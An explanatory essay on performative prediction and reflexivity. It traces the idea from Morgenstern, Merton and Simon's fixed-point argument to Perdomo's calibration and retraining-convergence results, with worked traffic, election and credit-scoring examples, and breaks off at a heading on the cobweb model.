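# Performative prediction and reflexivity: whether an agent's influence makes its world harder to predict

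## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A performative prediction changes the outcome it predicts once someone publishes it or acts on it. It is one form of reflexivity, a two-way link in which beliefs about a situation change the situation, which then changes the beliefs. Economists, sociologists and investors have studied such loops under various names for about a century, and machine-learning researchers joined them in 2020.

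Road traffic is the usual example. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a crowd driving away from a concert. An accident partly blocks the main road, and a navigation app lists a smaller cross-country road as the fastest route. A few drivers can save time by following the app, but if most of them follow it, they fill the small road and make the predicted travel time wrong. Real drivers also respond to such forecasts. Le (2020) gave tourists in the Yatsugatake area of Japan an app that estimated the coming congestion on the way back to Tokyo. The results suggest that about 40% of those travelling by car would make an extra stop if the road home was congested, which is enough to change the congestion being forecast.

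As a navigation app gains users, the company behind it collects data from more phones on the road and can predict traffic better. But more drivers also follow the app's advice, so the company has more influence on the traffic it is trying to predict. Does this growing influence cancel out the improvement in its predictions? The same question arises for any agent (a person, firm, government or machine that acts towards goals) whose actions are large relative to its surroundings, such as a central bank or a fund that holds much of one market.

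Even among traffic models, results differ on whether traffic settles into a predictable pattern when drivers use routing apps. In *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023) studied a network in which some drivers follow an app and the rest keep to fixed habits. They proved that traffic settles into a stable equilibrium, although, depending on the share of app users, some of it may be unable to get through and queue at the start. A steady queue is at least easy to forecast. In *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020) found conditions under which traffic does not settle. When routing apps are in general use, drivers can keep switching from one highway to another, which makes congestion swing back and forth.

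### Where the idea comes from

The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised the problem in 1928, when many of his colleagues hoped that new statistical methods would let them forecast the economy. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount his argument in *Performative Prediction*, a forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that alters the outcome being forecast. Morgenstern concluded that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) named the opposite case, in which a prediction makes itself come true. In his parable, a sound bank fails in 1932 because a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. He applied the idea mainly to American race relations. White unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they regarded them as strikebreakers, and the exclusion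 left many of them with little choice but to break strikes. Merton mentioned forecasts that defeat themselves only in a footnote, under the name "suicidal prophecy". In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas extended the problem to economic policy, arguing that people adjust their behaviour when a government changes its rules, so past statistics are a poor guide to a new policy.

In 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper wrote about how predictions influence the events they concern, which he called the Oedipus effect. George Soros, whom Popper had tutored, applied the idea to markets in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987), arguing that traders' beliefs move prices and that prices then affect the underlying businesses and assets. He called this reflexivity and credited it with much of his success as a trader. Mainstream economists took little notice until the crash of 2008, after which journals began to discuss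 it. In 2009 Soros funded the Institute for New Economic Thinking, hoping it would develop the idea further.

Machine-learning researchers had long trained models on the assumption that a model's outputs don't change the process that generates the data. Juan Perdomo and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2020, in the paper that gave performative prediction its name. The word "performative", as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, comes from the philosophy of language. Someone who says "I apologize" is performing an apology rather than describing one. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works in the field. Morgenstern worried about one central forecast of the whole economy, whereas a machine-learning model typically makes a separate prediction for each person, and each prediction can change what that person does.

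### The feedback slope

One line of algebra can represent the simplest version of all these cases:

outcome = m + b × forecast + noise

Here m is the average outcome when the forecast is zero, and the noise is random influences that average to zero and that the forecaster cannot foresee. The feedback slope b is how far the outcome moves when the forecast moves by one unit. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) distinguishes a prophecy that fulfilled itself from one that was simply right by asking whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome. The slope measures how large that difference would be. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what caused the outcome. The definition of b does not include this condition, and a forecaster may know its own slope exactly.

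Astronomers' predictions of Halley's comet have a slope of zero because they don't affect its orbit. Merton contrasted them with predictions about human affairs, and held that only in human affairs do predictions feed back on what they predict. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, argues instead that this feedback requires agents who form a belief about the prediction and adjust their behaviour to reach their goals, and that humans are only the agents we happen to find doing so.

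Suppose the delay on another road will be 30 minutes if the app forecasts no delay, so m is 30, and the slope is −0.5. A forecast of 30 minutes drives away enough cars to cut the delay to 15. A forecast of 20 is correct, because 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 20. A forecast that is still correct after the world reacts to it is called a fixed point. Where there is noise, "correct" means correct on average. If the forecaster announces 21 instead, the delay falls to 19.5, so the forecast is 1.5 minutes too high.

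A forecast one unit away from the fixed point misses by 1 − b units, which gives the older terms "self-negating" and "self-fulfilling" an exact meaning. When the slope b is negative, forecasts are self-negating: the outcome moves away from the forecast and every error grows. Harel repeats a familiar example in which an economist predicts a wheat glut and a fall in price, farmers use their land for something else, and the glut never comes. When b is positive, forecasts are self-fulfilling. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a video site that displays a film prominently because its model predicts that a visitor will like it, which makes the visitor more likely to watch. If b is between 0 and 1, the outcome moves part of the way toward the forecast and errors shrink. If b is above 1, the outcome overshoots the forecast, as in a bank run where news that a tenth of depositors are withdrawing their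 money leads more than a tenth to do so.

The share of drivers who use the app affects the slope b. Suppose that each extra minute of forecast delay sends 1% of the app's users to another road, and that the delay shrinks by a minute for every 1% of traffic that leaves the original road. If half of all drivers use the app, the slope is −0.5. If only 2% use it, the slope is −0.02, and a forecast of 30 minutes leads to a delay of 29.4 minutes. The owner of the smaller app could ignore the feedback with little loss of accuracy.

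In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome using routes from several commercial services. They raised the share of drivers following these routes from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. In heavy traffic, the number of road segments in use rose by at most about 1% until between a quarter and a half of drivers followed the routes, then fell. At full adoption it was 12–14% lower in Florence, 4–7% lower in Milan and 10–14% lower in Rome, because cars had bunched on the same main roads. Carbon dioxide emissions fell at low adoption, but in several cases the benefit shrank or reversed as adoption rose. In Rome, heavy use of Bing Maps left emissions 9.1% above the level without any navigation service.

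So a service's effect on traffic grows with its share of drivers, though not linearly. But the simulations do not measure forecast error. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, which made the services rely on typical traffic, so the simulated congestion never affected the routes they recommended.

Reach does not guarantee influence either, because an agent's size matters only if people or things react to it. Wisconsin's public schools have used an early-warning system that gives pupils risk scores. If it worked as intended, its slope would be negative, since staff would help the pupils with high scores and prevent the predicted trouble. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Social Prediction* summarises a large evaluation that found the scores were highly accurate but the system had no effect.

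An agent can change what it forecasts without publishing the forecast. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani argued that a public forecast can still come true, and they contrasted public predictions with private ones that have no causal power. That contrast leaves out forecasters who keep a prediction private but act on it. A hospital may estimate a patient's risk of readmission and never show the patient the score, yet a high score can trigger follow-up care that prevents the readmission. Fybish and Susnjak discuss this alongside models that predict death, where a high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and lending models, where a high predicted risk of default brings a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A very large agent may well have more influence through its actions than through publishing its forecasts. A fund that expects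 a share to rise and buys a tenth of the company will probably push up the price, whether or not it tells anyone why. The "forecast" in the model therefore also represents whatever the agent does because of its forecast.

A single slope is too crude for a model that scores millions of people. Perdomo and colleagues used a distribution map instead: the rule that gives, for each model an agent might deploy, the data the world would then produce. If θ (theta) denotes the settings of a model, the map assigns to each θ a probability distribution D(θ) over people's characteristics and outcomes. For a bank's credit model, D(θ) reflects the borrowers who default because of their high interest rates, and also the applicants who rearrange their payments to earn a better score. The counterpart of the slope is the map's sensitivity. A map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of settings θ and θ′,

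W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖

where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the distance between the two settings, and W, the Wasserstein distance, is the least average distance over which one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other. In the one-line model θ is just the forecast. Raising it by one unit slides the whole distribution of outcomes by b and leaves its shape alone, so the smallest ε that works is b without its sign.

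In the general map, unlike in the one-line model, deploying a model can change the spread of outcomes as well as their average. The map's basic form has no memory, so the same model produces the same data however often the agent has deployed it before.

### What "predictable" can mean

Someone who calls a world predictable may mean that a correct forecast (a fixed point) exists. They may mean that a forecaster can find it by learning from experience. Or they may mean that outcomes lie close to the forecaster's best forecast. A world can be predictable in one of these senses but not in another.

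Even when a correct forecast exists, a natural way of learning can lead away from it. Let m be 100 and b be −1.5, with no noise. The correct forecast is 40. A forecaster who starts at 50 sees an outcome of 25, forecasts 25 next time and sees 62.5, then forecasts 62.5 and sees 6.25. Each miss is larger than the last. Drawing a straight line through the first two rounds would be enough to find the correct forecast, so the failure is partly due to the forecaster's method. Real drivers often do better. In the route-choice experiments that Cambridge Judge Business School (2017) describes, roads that were underused one day were much busier the next, but after some fluctuation people settled into a predictable pattern. Similarly, in the laboratory experiment in *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, giving information to all users was counterproductive at first but led to more efficient outcomes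 once they had adjusted. Efficiency is not the same as forecast accuracy, but the result shows that people's first response to a forecast can be a poor guide to their eventual one.

A forecaster may also find the correct forecast and still face large errors. In the road example, where the delay is 30 − 0.5 × forecast, suppose accidents and weather add noise of about 15 minutes either way. The forecaster can learn from experience that a forecast of 20 minutes is right on average, but the delay on a given day may be 5 minutes or 35, and no choice of forecast will remove that variation.

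Forecast errors can be small even when no correct forecast exists. Suppose a builder paces the work to whatever completion date the developer announces, but always finishes two days late. The slope is 1 and m is 2, so no date the developer could announce is correct. But the error is always two days, and most people would call that very predictable.

A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster can achieve this by saying "30%" every morning, but that doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Calibration can also mislead when forecasts affect outcomes. Suppose that doctors withdraw treatment from every patient to whom a model assigns a 90% chance of death, and that nine in ten of these patients then die. The model is perfectly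 calibrated, but we can't tell from its record how many patients would have lived with treatment, because none of them received it. Merton described the same problem in bank runs, where the person who predicted the collapse "will cite the actual course of events as proof that he was right", even though the bank was solvent until people believed him.

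## Whether a published forecast can still come true

Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because correcting them for people's responses leads to a regress. Suppose an economist forecasts a boom, and firms respond in a way that makes the forecast wrong. If the economist publishes a new forecast that allows for this response, firms respond to that one and make it wrong too, and the same can happen to every later correction. Morgenstern saw a similar regress in the contest between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, each trying to act on what the other expects.

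*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) and Herbert Simon's article on election forecasts from the same year showed what is wrong with this argument. A forecaster who keeps correcting the last figure may never finish, but a correct figure may still exist. A forecaster who knows how people would respond to every possible figure can look for one that will still be correct after they respond, and publish that one first. On the road where the delay is 30 minutes minus half the forecast, that figure is 20 minutes.

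### The curve and the diagonal

A square graph can show the published forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome that follows, such as a candidate's share of the vote, on the vertical axis. Both axes run from 0 to 1. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right marks the points where the outcome equals the forecast. A second line, the reaction curve, gives the outcome that would follow each forecast.

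If R(p) is the outcome that follows a forecast p, and both lie between 0 and 1, the forecast is correct wherever the curve of R meets the diagonal R(p) = p. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at p = 0, because the outcome cannot be less than 0, and ends on or below it at p = 1, because the outcome cannot be more than 1. If R is continuous, the curve must meet the diagonal at least once, so at least one forecast would come true if published. This is the one-variable case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology that also covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

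The proof requires limits on the outcome as well as an unbroken curve. No forecast can be correct for the builder who always finishes two days after the announced date, because the finish date can keep moving later without limit. If the contract made the builder stop on day 100, an announcement of day 100 would be correct.

But the proof holds no matter how strongly the forecast affects the outcome, because the curve has to meet the diagonal however steep it is. So a forecaster's influence cannot by itself rule out a correct forecast.

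### An election with numbers

Simon considered voters who switch to the candidate a poll shows ahead (the bandwagon effect) or to the one behind (the underdog effect). Suppose candidate A would win 57% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. A forecast of 50% changes no votes, but each point above 50 lowers A's share by 0.4 points, because some voters sympathise with the underdog. If a pollster publishes 57%, A wins 54.2%. If the pollster publishes 54.2%, A wins 55.3%. If the pollster publishes 55%, A's share falls two points to 55%, and the forecast is correct.

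Now suppose each point forecast above 50% lowers A's share by 1.5 points. Publishing 57% then pushes A down to 46.5%, so the forecast makes its predicted winner lose. If each result were published as the next forecast, the misses would grow. A forecast of 52.8% would still be correct, because publishing it would lower A's share by 4.2 points, from 57% to 52.8%.

With bandwagons, the curve can cross the diagonal more than once. Suppose candidates A and B are tied, each has a loyal fifth of the electorate, and every point of A's forecast above or below 50% moves A's share by 1.5 points in the same direction, until the trailing candidate has only loyal voters left. A trusted pollster could then publish a forecast of 20%, 50% or 80% for A and be right, and publishing 20% or 80% would decide the election.

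### What the forecaster has to know

To find a correct forecast in this way, the forecaster must know the reaction curve. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this is demanding, and that a correct forecast may exist without forecasters ever discovering it. In Grunberg and Modigliani's model of a commodity market, the price depends on what suppliers expect it to be, and their expectations depend partly on how far they believe the published forecast. Each degree of belief produces a different curve and so a different correct forecast. In the election with the stronger underdog effect, if only half of the affected voters believe the pollster, the correct forecast is 54%, and a pollster who publishes 52.8% misses by 2.1 points.

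Grunberg and Modigliani did not think that allowing for people's reactions to a published forecast added much to the forecaster's task. They reasoned that anyone who can forecast an outcome privately must already know how people form expectations and act on them, and can therefore work out how people will react to a public forecast. But a good private forecast doesn't seem to require that knowledge. For example, it might be based on records of elections held without polls, which contain no evidence about how voters would react to a poll.

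In Palacio-Vera's own model, people revise their expectations after each error, and how much the forecaster's credibility matters depends on whether people imitate one another. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam do the opposite of what they expect others to do. If enough people behave like this, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe the forecast. Depositors in a bank run do what they expect others to do. If everyone behaves like this and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one is not.

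Some reactions to a forecast cannot be known in advance because nobody has thought of them yet. Harel imagines a physicist who calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. The warning leads an engineer to invent one that can. Harel accepts that people also invent things without hearing a forecast, so creativity limits private forecasts too. But a published forecast can prompt an invention that would otherwise be very unlikely.

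In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) continued Grunberg and Modigliani's investigation with a general model of exchange under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### When reactions jump

Simon's critics attacked the assumption that the curve has no breaks. As Harel recounts, the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected in 1982 that votes come in whole numbers, so a vote share is not a continuous quantity and Brouwer's theorem does not apply. In a town of ten voters, for example, a candidate's share can take only eleven values. In *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, Øfsti and Østerberg (1982) argued that even a huge electorate reacts in steps, because newspapers print rounded figures and most voters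 would treat 42.8752% as 43% anyway.

Simon published a reply to his critics the same year and returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). The dispute continued in 1998, when the cosmologist John Barrow, who had repeated the objection in a book, wrote to the *Times Higher Education Supplement* to reject the economist Steven Durlauf's charge that it "completely misses the point".

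Restricting forecasts to whole numbers of votes does little harm on its own. Suppose that in an electorate of a million, raising the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than one vote. The result is at or above a forecast of zero and at or below a forecast of a million, so some forecast in that range must come within one vote of the result. Rounding to whole percentages causes slightly more error, but with the weaker underdog effect, a pollster can still get within 0.7 of a point.

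The serious problem arises when many people change their behavior at the same forecast figure. Suppose 400,000 people always vote for A, 400,000 always vote for B, and 200,000 vote for whichever candidate the forecast shows behind, or for A if it shows a tie. A then gets 600,000 votes if the forecast gives A half the vote or less, and 400,000 if it gives A more than half. The curve jumps over the diagonal without touching it, so no forecast can come true. The closest forecast, a tie, is wrong by 100,000 votes, and no forecast predicts the right winner.

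Prices can produce jumps too. Harel cites Henshel's example of shops that charge $39.99 because many customers will not pay $40. If the shops are right, demand drops suddenly at $40. Henshel suspected that Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem was flawless but applied to no actual cases. In *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), Grunberg still held that at least one correct prediction exists for most self-defeating forecasts.

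Jumps are likely wherever an organisation acts on a cut-off. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra attention to pupils whose predicted probability of graduating is below a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60%, and a pupil has a 55% chance of graduating without help and a 70% chance with it. Any forecast below 60% is then too low, because the pupil gets help and has a 70% chance, while any forecast of 60% or more is too high, because the pupil gets no help and has a 55% chance.

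### Mixing two forecasts

A forecaster can overcome such jumps, in a limited sense, by choosing between forecasts at random. In Perdomo's example, the forecaster publishes a probability p for a single yes-or-no event. The true probability then becomes p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is above 0.5, so every forecast is wrong by 0.01.

Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between publishing 0.5 and 0.501. The event has a probability of 0.51 when the forecast is 0.5, and 0.491 when it is 0.501. The average forecast is 0.5005, and the event happens on 50.05% of days.

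Neither forecast is correct, but the errors cancel because one is 0.01 too low and the other is 0.01 too high. Whether that is good enough depends on the test. In Perdomo's framework, a test is a rule for weighting each error according to the forecast and any information about the case. A forecaster passes if the weighted errors average roughly zero. A continuous test gives almost the same weight to errors at 0.5 and at 0.501, so they nearly cancel, and the forecaster can bring the average as close to zero as desired by moving the two forecasts closer together. The errors do not cancel under a discontinuous test that counts only the days with a forecast of exactly 0.5, because the event happened on 51% of those days.

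The same method works for the pupil. If the school's model gives 60% two times in three and a figure just below 60% the rest of the time, about 60% of many such pupils will graduate, in line with the average forecast. But the school would then be choosing at random which of these pupils to help.

### Calibration against an adversary

The forecaster in these examples knew the reaction curve. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can learn suitable forecasts without knowing the curve, using methods that stay calibrated even when an adversary chooses the outcomes. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra pioneered such methods in a 1998 paper.

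An adversary who controlled the weather and heard each forecast first could make every forecast look bad, by bringing rain whenever the stated chance was below 50% and keeping the day dry otherwise. Foster and Vohra's forecaster draws each figure at random, and the adversary has to choose the weather before seeing the draw. The forecaster can then be calibrated in the long run whatever the adversary does, even if the adversary knows the method and the whole record. Dwork, Hays and colleagues also randomise their forecasts in *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024), so the forecasts can pass tests whose results can jump when the forecast changes slightly.

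People who react to a published forecast, however, have already seen the draw. Perdomo therefore uses methods that work even if the adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, though they guarantee only that the forecasts pass continuous tests. One is K29, an algorithm that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2005. For each possible forecast, K29 adds up the past errors, typically giving more weight to those made at similar forecasts. The sum is positive if outcomes have tended to be higher than nearby forecasts, and negative if they have tended to be lower. K29 picks 1 if the sum is positive at 1, 0 if it is negative at 0, and otherwise a forecast where the sum is zero. Whatever the adversary then does, the new error cannot add to an existing imbalance. The total weighted error after T rounds therefore grows no faster than the square root of T, and the average error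 shrinks toward zero.

The sum changes smoothly from one figure to the next, so K29 can find a zero for the same reason that an unbroken curve must meet the diagonal. The forecaster can guarantee this smoothness by choosing smooth weights, whereas Simon's proof depended on the public's reaction being smooth, which a forecaster cannot control.

Perdomo then converts the method into a forecasting rule for new cases. The forecaster runs it for n rounds, keeps the n rules it used along the way, and picks one of them at random for each new case. For a collection of C tests, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average weighted error on every test is at most

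Regret(n)/n + 4 × √((log C + log(1/δ)) / n)

Here Regret(n) is the largest total weighted error that the original method can build up over n rounds. For K29 it is at most √(C × n), so both terms shrink as 1/√n, and quadrupling n halves the bound. With a hundred tests and δ = 1%, the bound is about 0.22 after 10,000 rounds and 0.022 after a million. These are worst-case figures, and actual errors may be much smaller.

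The reaction curve can have any shape, including jumps, but the theorem has other conditions. Outcomes must stay within known limits. The forecast may affect the outcome but not the information it is based on. For example, a predicted risk of heart disease can change a patient's treatment but not the patient's age or smoking history. A credit score breaks this condition if applicants rearrange their payments to improve it. Each round must also be a fresh draw from the same population, and the reaction to a given forecast must stay the same. A person's outcome can depend on that person's own forecast, but not on what the forecaster told other people or published last year.

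### Calibrated but uninformative

Forecasts that pass all these tests may still be of little use. In Perdomo's example, the coin-tossing forecaster always publishes about 0.5 and the event happens about half the time. If we count the event as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, the squared error is about 0.25 every day. The forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. If the forecaster had published 1 every day, the event would have happened on 99% of days and the squared error would have averaged 0.01. Publishing 0 every day would have done equally well.

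The forecaster has no more informative way to pass the tests. Forecasts at or below 0.5 are always too low, and forecasts above it are always too high. The errors therefore all have the same sign in any continuous test that puts weight only on forecasts well below 0.5, or only on forecasts well above it. To pass every continuous test, the forecaster has to stay close to 0.5. Someone who always publishes 1 fails narrowly, with a calibration error of 0.01, because the event happens 99% of the time rather than 100%. Their squared error, however, is 25 times smaller than that of a forecaster who stays close to 0.5.

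Perdomo relates this to two standards for judging a model. A model is performatively stable if no other model has lower error on the data that its own use produces. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when we judge each model on the data that model would produce. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, Perdomo proves that a forecaster who passes the right tests is performatively stable. The coin-tossing forecaster is stable, yet has essentially the highest error possible in the example. On the record those forecasts produced, a rival who always predicted 1 would have been wrong half the time, with an average squared error of 0.5. The record contains no sign that publishing 1 would have made the event almost certain, and someone studying it might even conclude that the forecasts had no influence.

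Publishing 1 is more accurate only because it makes the event happen, and people may have good reasons not to want that.

### One forecast, or a world that does not repeat

Perdomo's theorem doesn't help an agent that acts only once, because nobody can tell from a single yes-or-no event whether a stated probability of 50% was right. Randomising doesn't help either, since errors in opposite directions cancel only over many rounds. If the reaction to the forecast has no jumps, Grunberg and Modigliani's result still implies that a correct forecast exists. But the agent has no earlier rounds to learn from, so it must predict the reaction from an understanding of the people involved. A fund about to sell a far larger holding than it has ever sold before is in roughly this position.

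An agent that makes a long series of forecasts can use the K29 algorithm to keep its average errors small, even if people react differently every time, because the algorithm's guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes. But the guarantee for new cases fails in a changing world, since a rule that did well on past reactions may do badly on the next.

The guarantee also depends on the number of rounds. Suppose a central bank publishes eight forecasts a year of an outcome measured from 0 to 1. After 20 years and 160 forecasts, K29 can keep the average error below about 0.08. If the bank has to pass a hundred different tests, the bound rises to 0.79, which is close to no guarantee.

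Growth in an agent's influence is enough to change how people react to its forecasts. When 2% of drivers used the navigation app, the correct forecast for the delay on the road was about 29.4 minutes. If the company still publishes 29.4 once half of all drivers use the app, the delay will be 15.3 minutes and the forecast will be 14.1 minutes too high. K29 would adjust as such errors built up, but its guarantee covers only the average error over the whole run. It puts no useful limit on the error of any single forecast made while the app is still gaining users.

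## When repeated correction settles and when it oscillates

A forecaster who doesn't know how the world will react can still publish a forecast, observe the outcome, and publish that outcome as the next forecast. In the running model, the outcome is m + b × forecast, with m = 10 and no noise. Starting from a forecast of 0, a feedback slope b of −0.5 gives outcomes of 10, 5, 7.5 and 6.25, which settle near the correct forecast of 6.67. If b is −1.5, the outcomes are 10, −5, 17.5 and −16.25, which swing further and further from the correct forecast of 4.

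Each round multiplies the forecast's distance from the correct forecast by the slope, b. The forecasts therefore settle if b is between −1 and 1, and they alternate between too high and too low if b is negative. At a slope of −0.5, a forecaster who starts 6.67 away is within 0.01 after ten rounds. At −1.5, a forecaster who starts 4 away is 231 away after ten rounds. At exactly −1, the forecasts alternate between 0 and 10 for ever. At 0.5, they climb through 10, 15 and 17.5 towards 20 without overshooting. At 1.5, they run through 10, 25 and 47.5, moving away from the correct forecast of −20.

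The growing swings might settle if the forecaster corrected in a different way. More data would not help, because the forecaster in this example already sees every outcome exactly.

### The general threshold

Perdomo and colleagues (2020) studied the same procedure for models with many settings and called it repeated risk minimization. The agent deploys a model, collects the data that result, finds the settings with the lowest average loss on those data, and deploys the new model. In symbols,

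θ(t+1) = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ(t))

where ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, or penalty, for using settings θ on a case z, and D is the distribution map. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges to a single performatively stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map, which generalises the size of the slope. The other two symbols describe the average loss, which can be pictured as a valley with the best model at the bottom. γ (gamma) is the minimum rate at which the sides get steeper as the settings move away from the bottom, and β (beta) is the maximum rate at which the steepness can change as the settings or the data change. A large γ means that the best model has a clearly lower loss than its neighbours, while a large β means that a small change in the data can tilt the valley and move its lowest point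 a long way.

The proof compares the data that result when the agent deploys two different models, θ and θ′. By the definition of ε, the two sets of data are at most ε × ‖θ − θ′‖ apart. A shift of that size changes the steepness of the average loss at any given model by at most εβ × ‖θ − θ′‖. The loss on the second set is flat at that set's best model, so the loss on the first set can be no steeper than εβ × ‖θ − θ′‖ at the same point. Steepness grows by at least γ for every unit of distance from the bottom, so the best models for the two sets are at most (εβ/γ) × ‖θ − θ′‖ apart.

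If εβ/γ is 0.5, each round of retraining at least halves the distance between any two models. Retraining leaves the stable model unchanged, so every other model moves towards it. For squared error, γ equals β, so the threshold for ε is 1, as in the one-line model. An agent can't get under the threshold by measuring its settings in different units. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that rescaling changes ε and γ/β together and leaves the condition unchanged.

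Retraining can fail at or above the threshold, though it doesn't always. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it can with an example in which the outcome equals 1 + ε × forecast. At ε = 1 no forecast is correct, and above 1 the forecasts diverge unless they start at the correct one.

Retraining can also fail when influence is weak, if the loss has no curvature. In another of their examples, the model's setting θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is ε × θ for the deployed θ, and the loss is the outcome times the new θ, up to a constant. Deploying 1 makes the outcome slightly positive, so the best new θ is −1. Deploying −1 makes the outcome slightly negative, so the best new θ is 1. Retraining alternates between the two for ever, however small a positive ε is, because the loss is linear in the new θ and any nonzero outcome puts its minimum at one end of the range.

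A jump in the world's reaction has a similar effect. Suppose the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who starts at 1 and then always forecasts the last outcome will alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely. No forecast is correct here, as with the voters and pupils in the previous section, and no finite ε bounds how sharply the outcome changes at the jump.

These results assume that the agent sees the whole distribution its model produces. With a finite sample at each round, Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee holds only if ε is below half the threshold, and only that the model gets within a chosen distance of the stable one. More data can shorten that distance but can't raise the threshold, which depends on how strongly the world reacts and on the shape of the loss.

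### Simulated loan applicants

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated bank. They used the records of 18,357 people from a public credit-scoring data set, about 45% of whom had defaulted. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict default from ten features. Applicants could alter three of these: the share of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines, and their number of real-estate loans. The simulation attached a penalty to changing a feature, and each applicant made the changes that best balanced this penalty against a lower predicted risk. These changes did not affect whether the applicant would default.

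In this set-up, an applicant moves each alterable feature by ε times the weight the model gives it. If the weight is 0.1, an ε of 0.01 moves the feature by a thousandth of a standard deviation, and an ε of 80 moves it by eight. The tested values of ε included both, and only 0.01 was below γ/β, which was at most about 0.027.

Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. In a version with only two features, both alterable, the model's settings oscillated at the larger value of ε. Perdomo and colleagues also tried a method that takes one small step per round instead of refitting the model completely. It settled more slowly, and only at small values of ε, but every value they tried was above their theorem's limit for that method. The limits in the theorems are evidently stricter than necessary, so retraining may still settle for an agent that exceeds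 them.

The applicants' reactions were an assumption of the simulation, so it illustrates the theorem, but a real bank can't use it to find its own threshold. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that few studies in this field use real-world experiments. Bank customers might take years to change their finances before applying again, and a bank that has deployed only one model can observe only the reaction to that model.

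Later theorems cover more realistic cases. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe work by Mofakhami and co-authors, who measure sensitivity by changes in a model's predictions instead of its internal settings. The loss then has to curve upwards only with respect to the predictions, a condition that neural networks meet much more easily. Li and Wai showed that when the loss has several valleys, a model can still reach a point where the loss on its own data is nearly flat, though it may not be the best model for that data. Brown and colleagues let new data depend on the previous data as well as the current model, for instance because only some of the applicants respond each year. They proved that retraining converges when both dependences are weak enough. Piliouras and Yu found that when several firms deploy models to the same population, retraining may converge but may also become chaotic.

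### Correcting by less

A forecaster can also move only part of the way towards each outcome. Let k be the share of the miss that it corrects:

new forecast = old forecast + k × (outcome − old forecast)

Each round now multiplies the distance from the correct forecast by 1 − k(1 − b). With the slope of −1.5, for which full correction failed, a k of 0.2 gives forecasts of 0, 2, 3 and 3.5, halving the distance to the correct forecast of 4 each round. The forecasts converge for any k between 0 and 0.8. If the slope is −9, k has to be below 0.2. In this model, forecasts can converge under self-negating feedback of any strength if the corrections are small enough.

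Taking smaller steps doesn't help when the slope is above 1. If b is 1.5 and the forecast is 0, the outcome is 10 but the correct forecast is −20, so any step towards the outcome moves the forecast further from the correct one. The general sensitivity ε ignores the sign of the feedback, so it treats slopes of 1.5 and −1.5 alike. This helps to explain a result of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, who proved that γ/β is also a sharp threshold for methods that take small steps. If ε is below γ/β, a suitable step size always leads to the stable model, but if ε is at or above it, in some cases no choice of step sizes does.

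They also compared releasing an updated model after every new observation with collecting many observations under one model before releasing the next. In their experiments, frequent release generally did better when feedback was weak, and waiting did better when it was strong. Their guarantees for both schedules require ε to be below the threshold.

Smaller corrections make a forecaster slower to adapt when the world changes for reasons other than the forecast. If forecasts don't affect the outcome, a forecaster who corrects 20% of the error each round (k = 0.2) needs ten rounds to remove 89% of an error that full correction would remove in one. A value of k that works today may also be too large later. With k at 0.5, forecasts settle as long as the slope is above −3. If the forecaster's influence then grows until the slope falls below −3, the same k produces widening swings.

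Another way to make a model less responsive is to raise γ by adding a penalty for large settings to its loss. Suppose the forecaster with a slope of −1.5 minimizes its squared error plus the square of the forecast. It then publishes half of the last outcome each time, and its forecasts settle at about 2.86. The outcome is then 5.71, so the forecast stays too low. A smaller penalty would cause less bias but might not stop the swings.

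### The cobweb model

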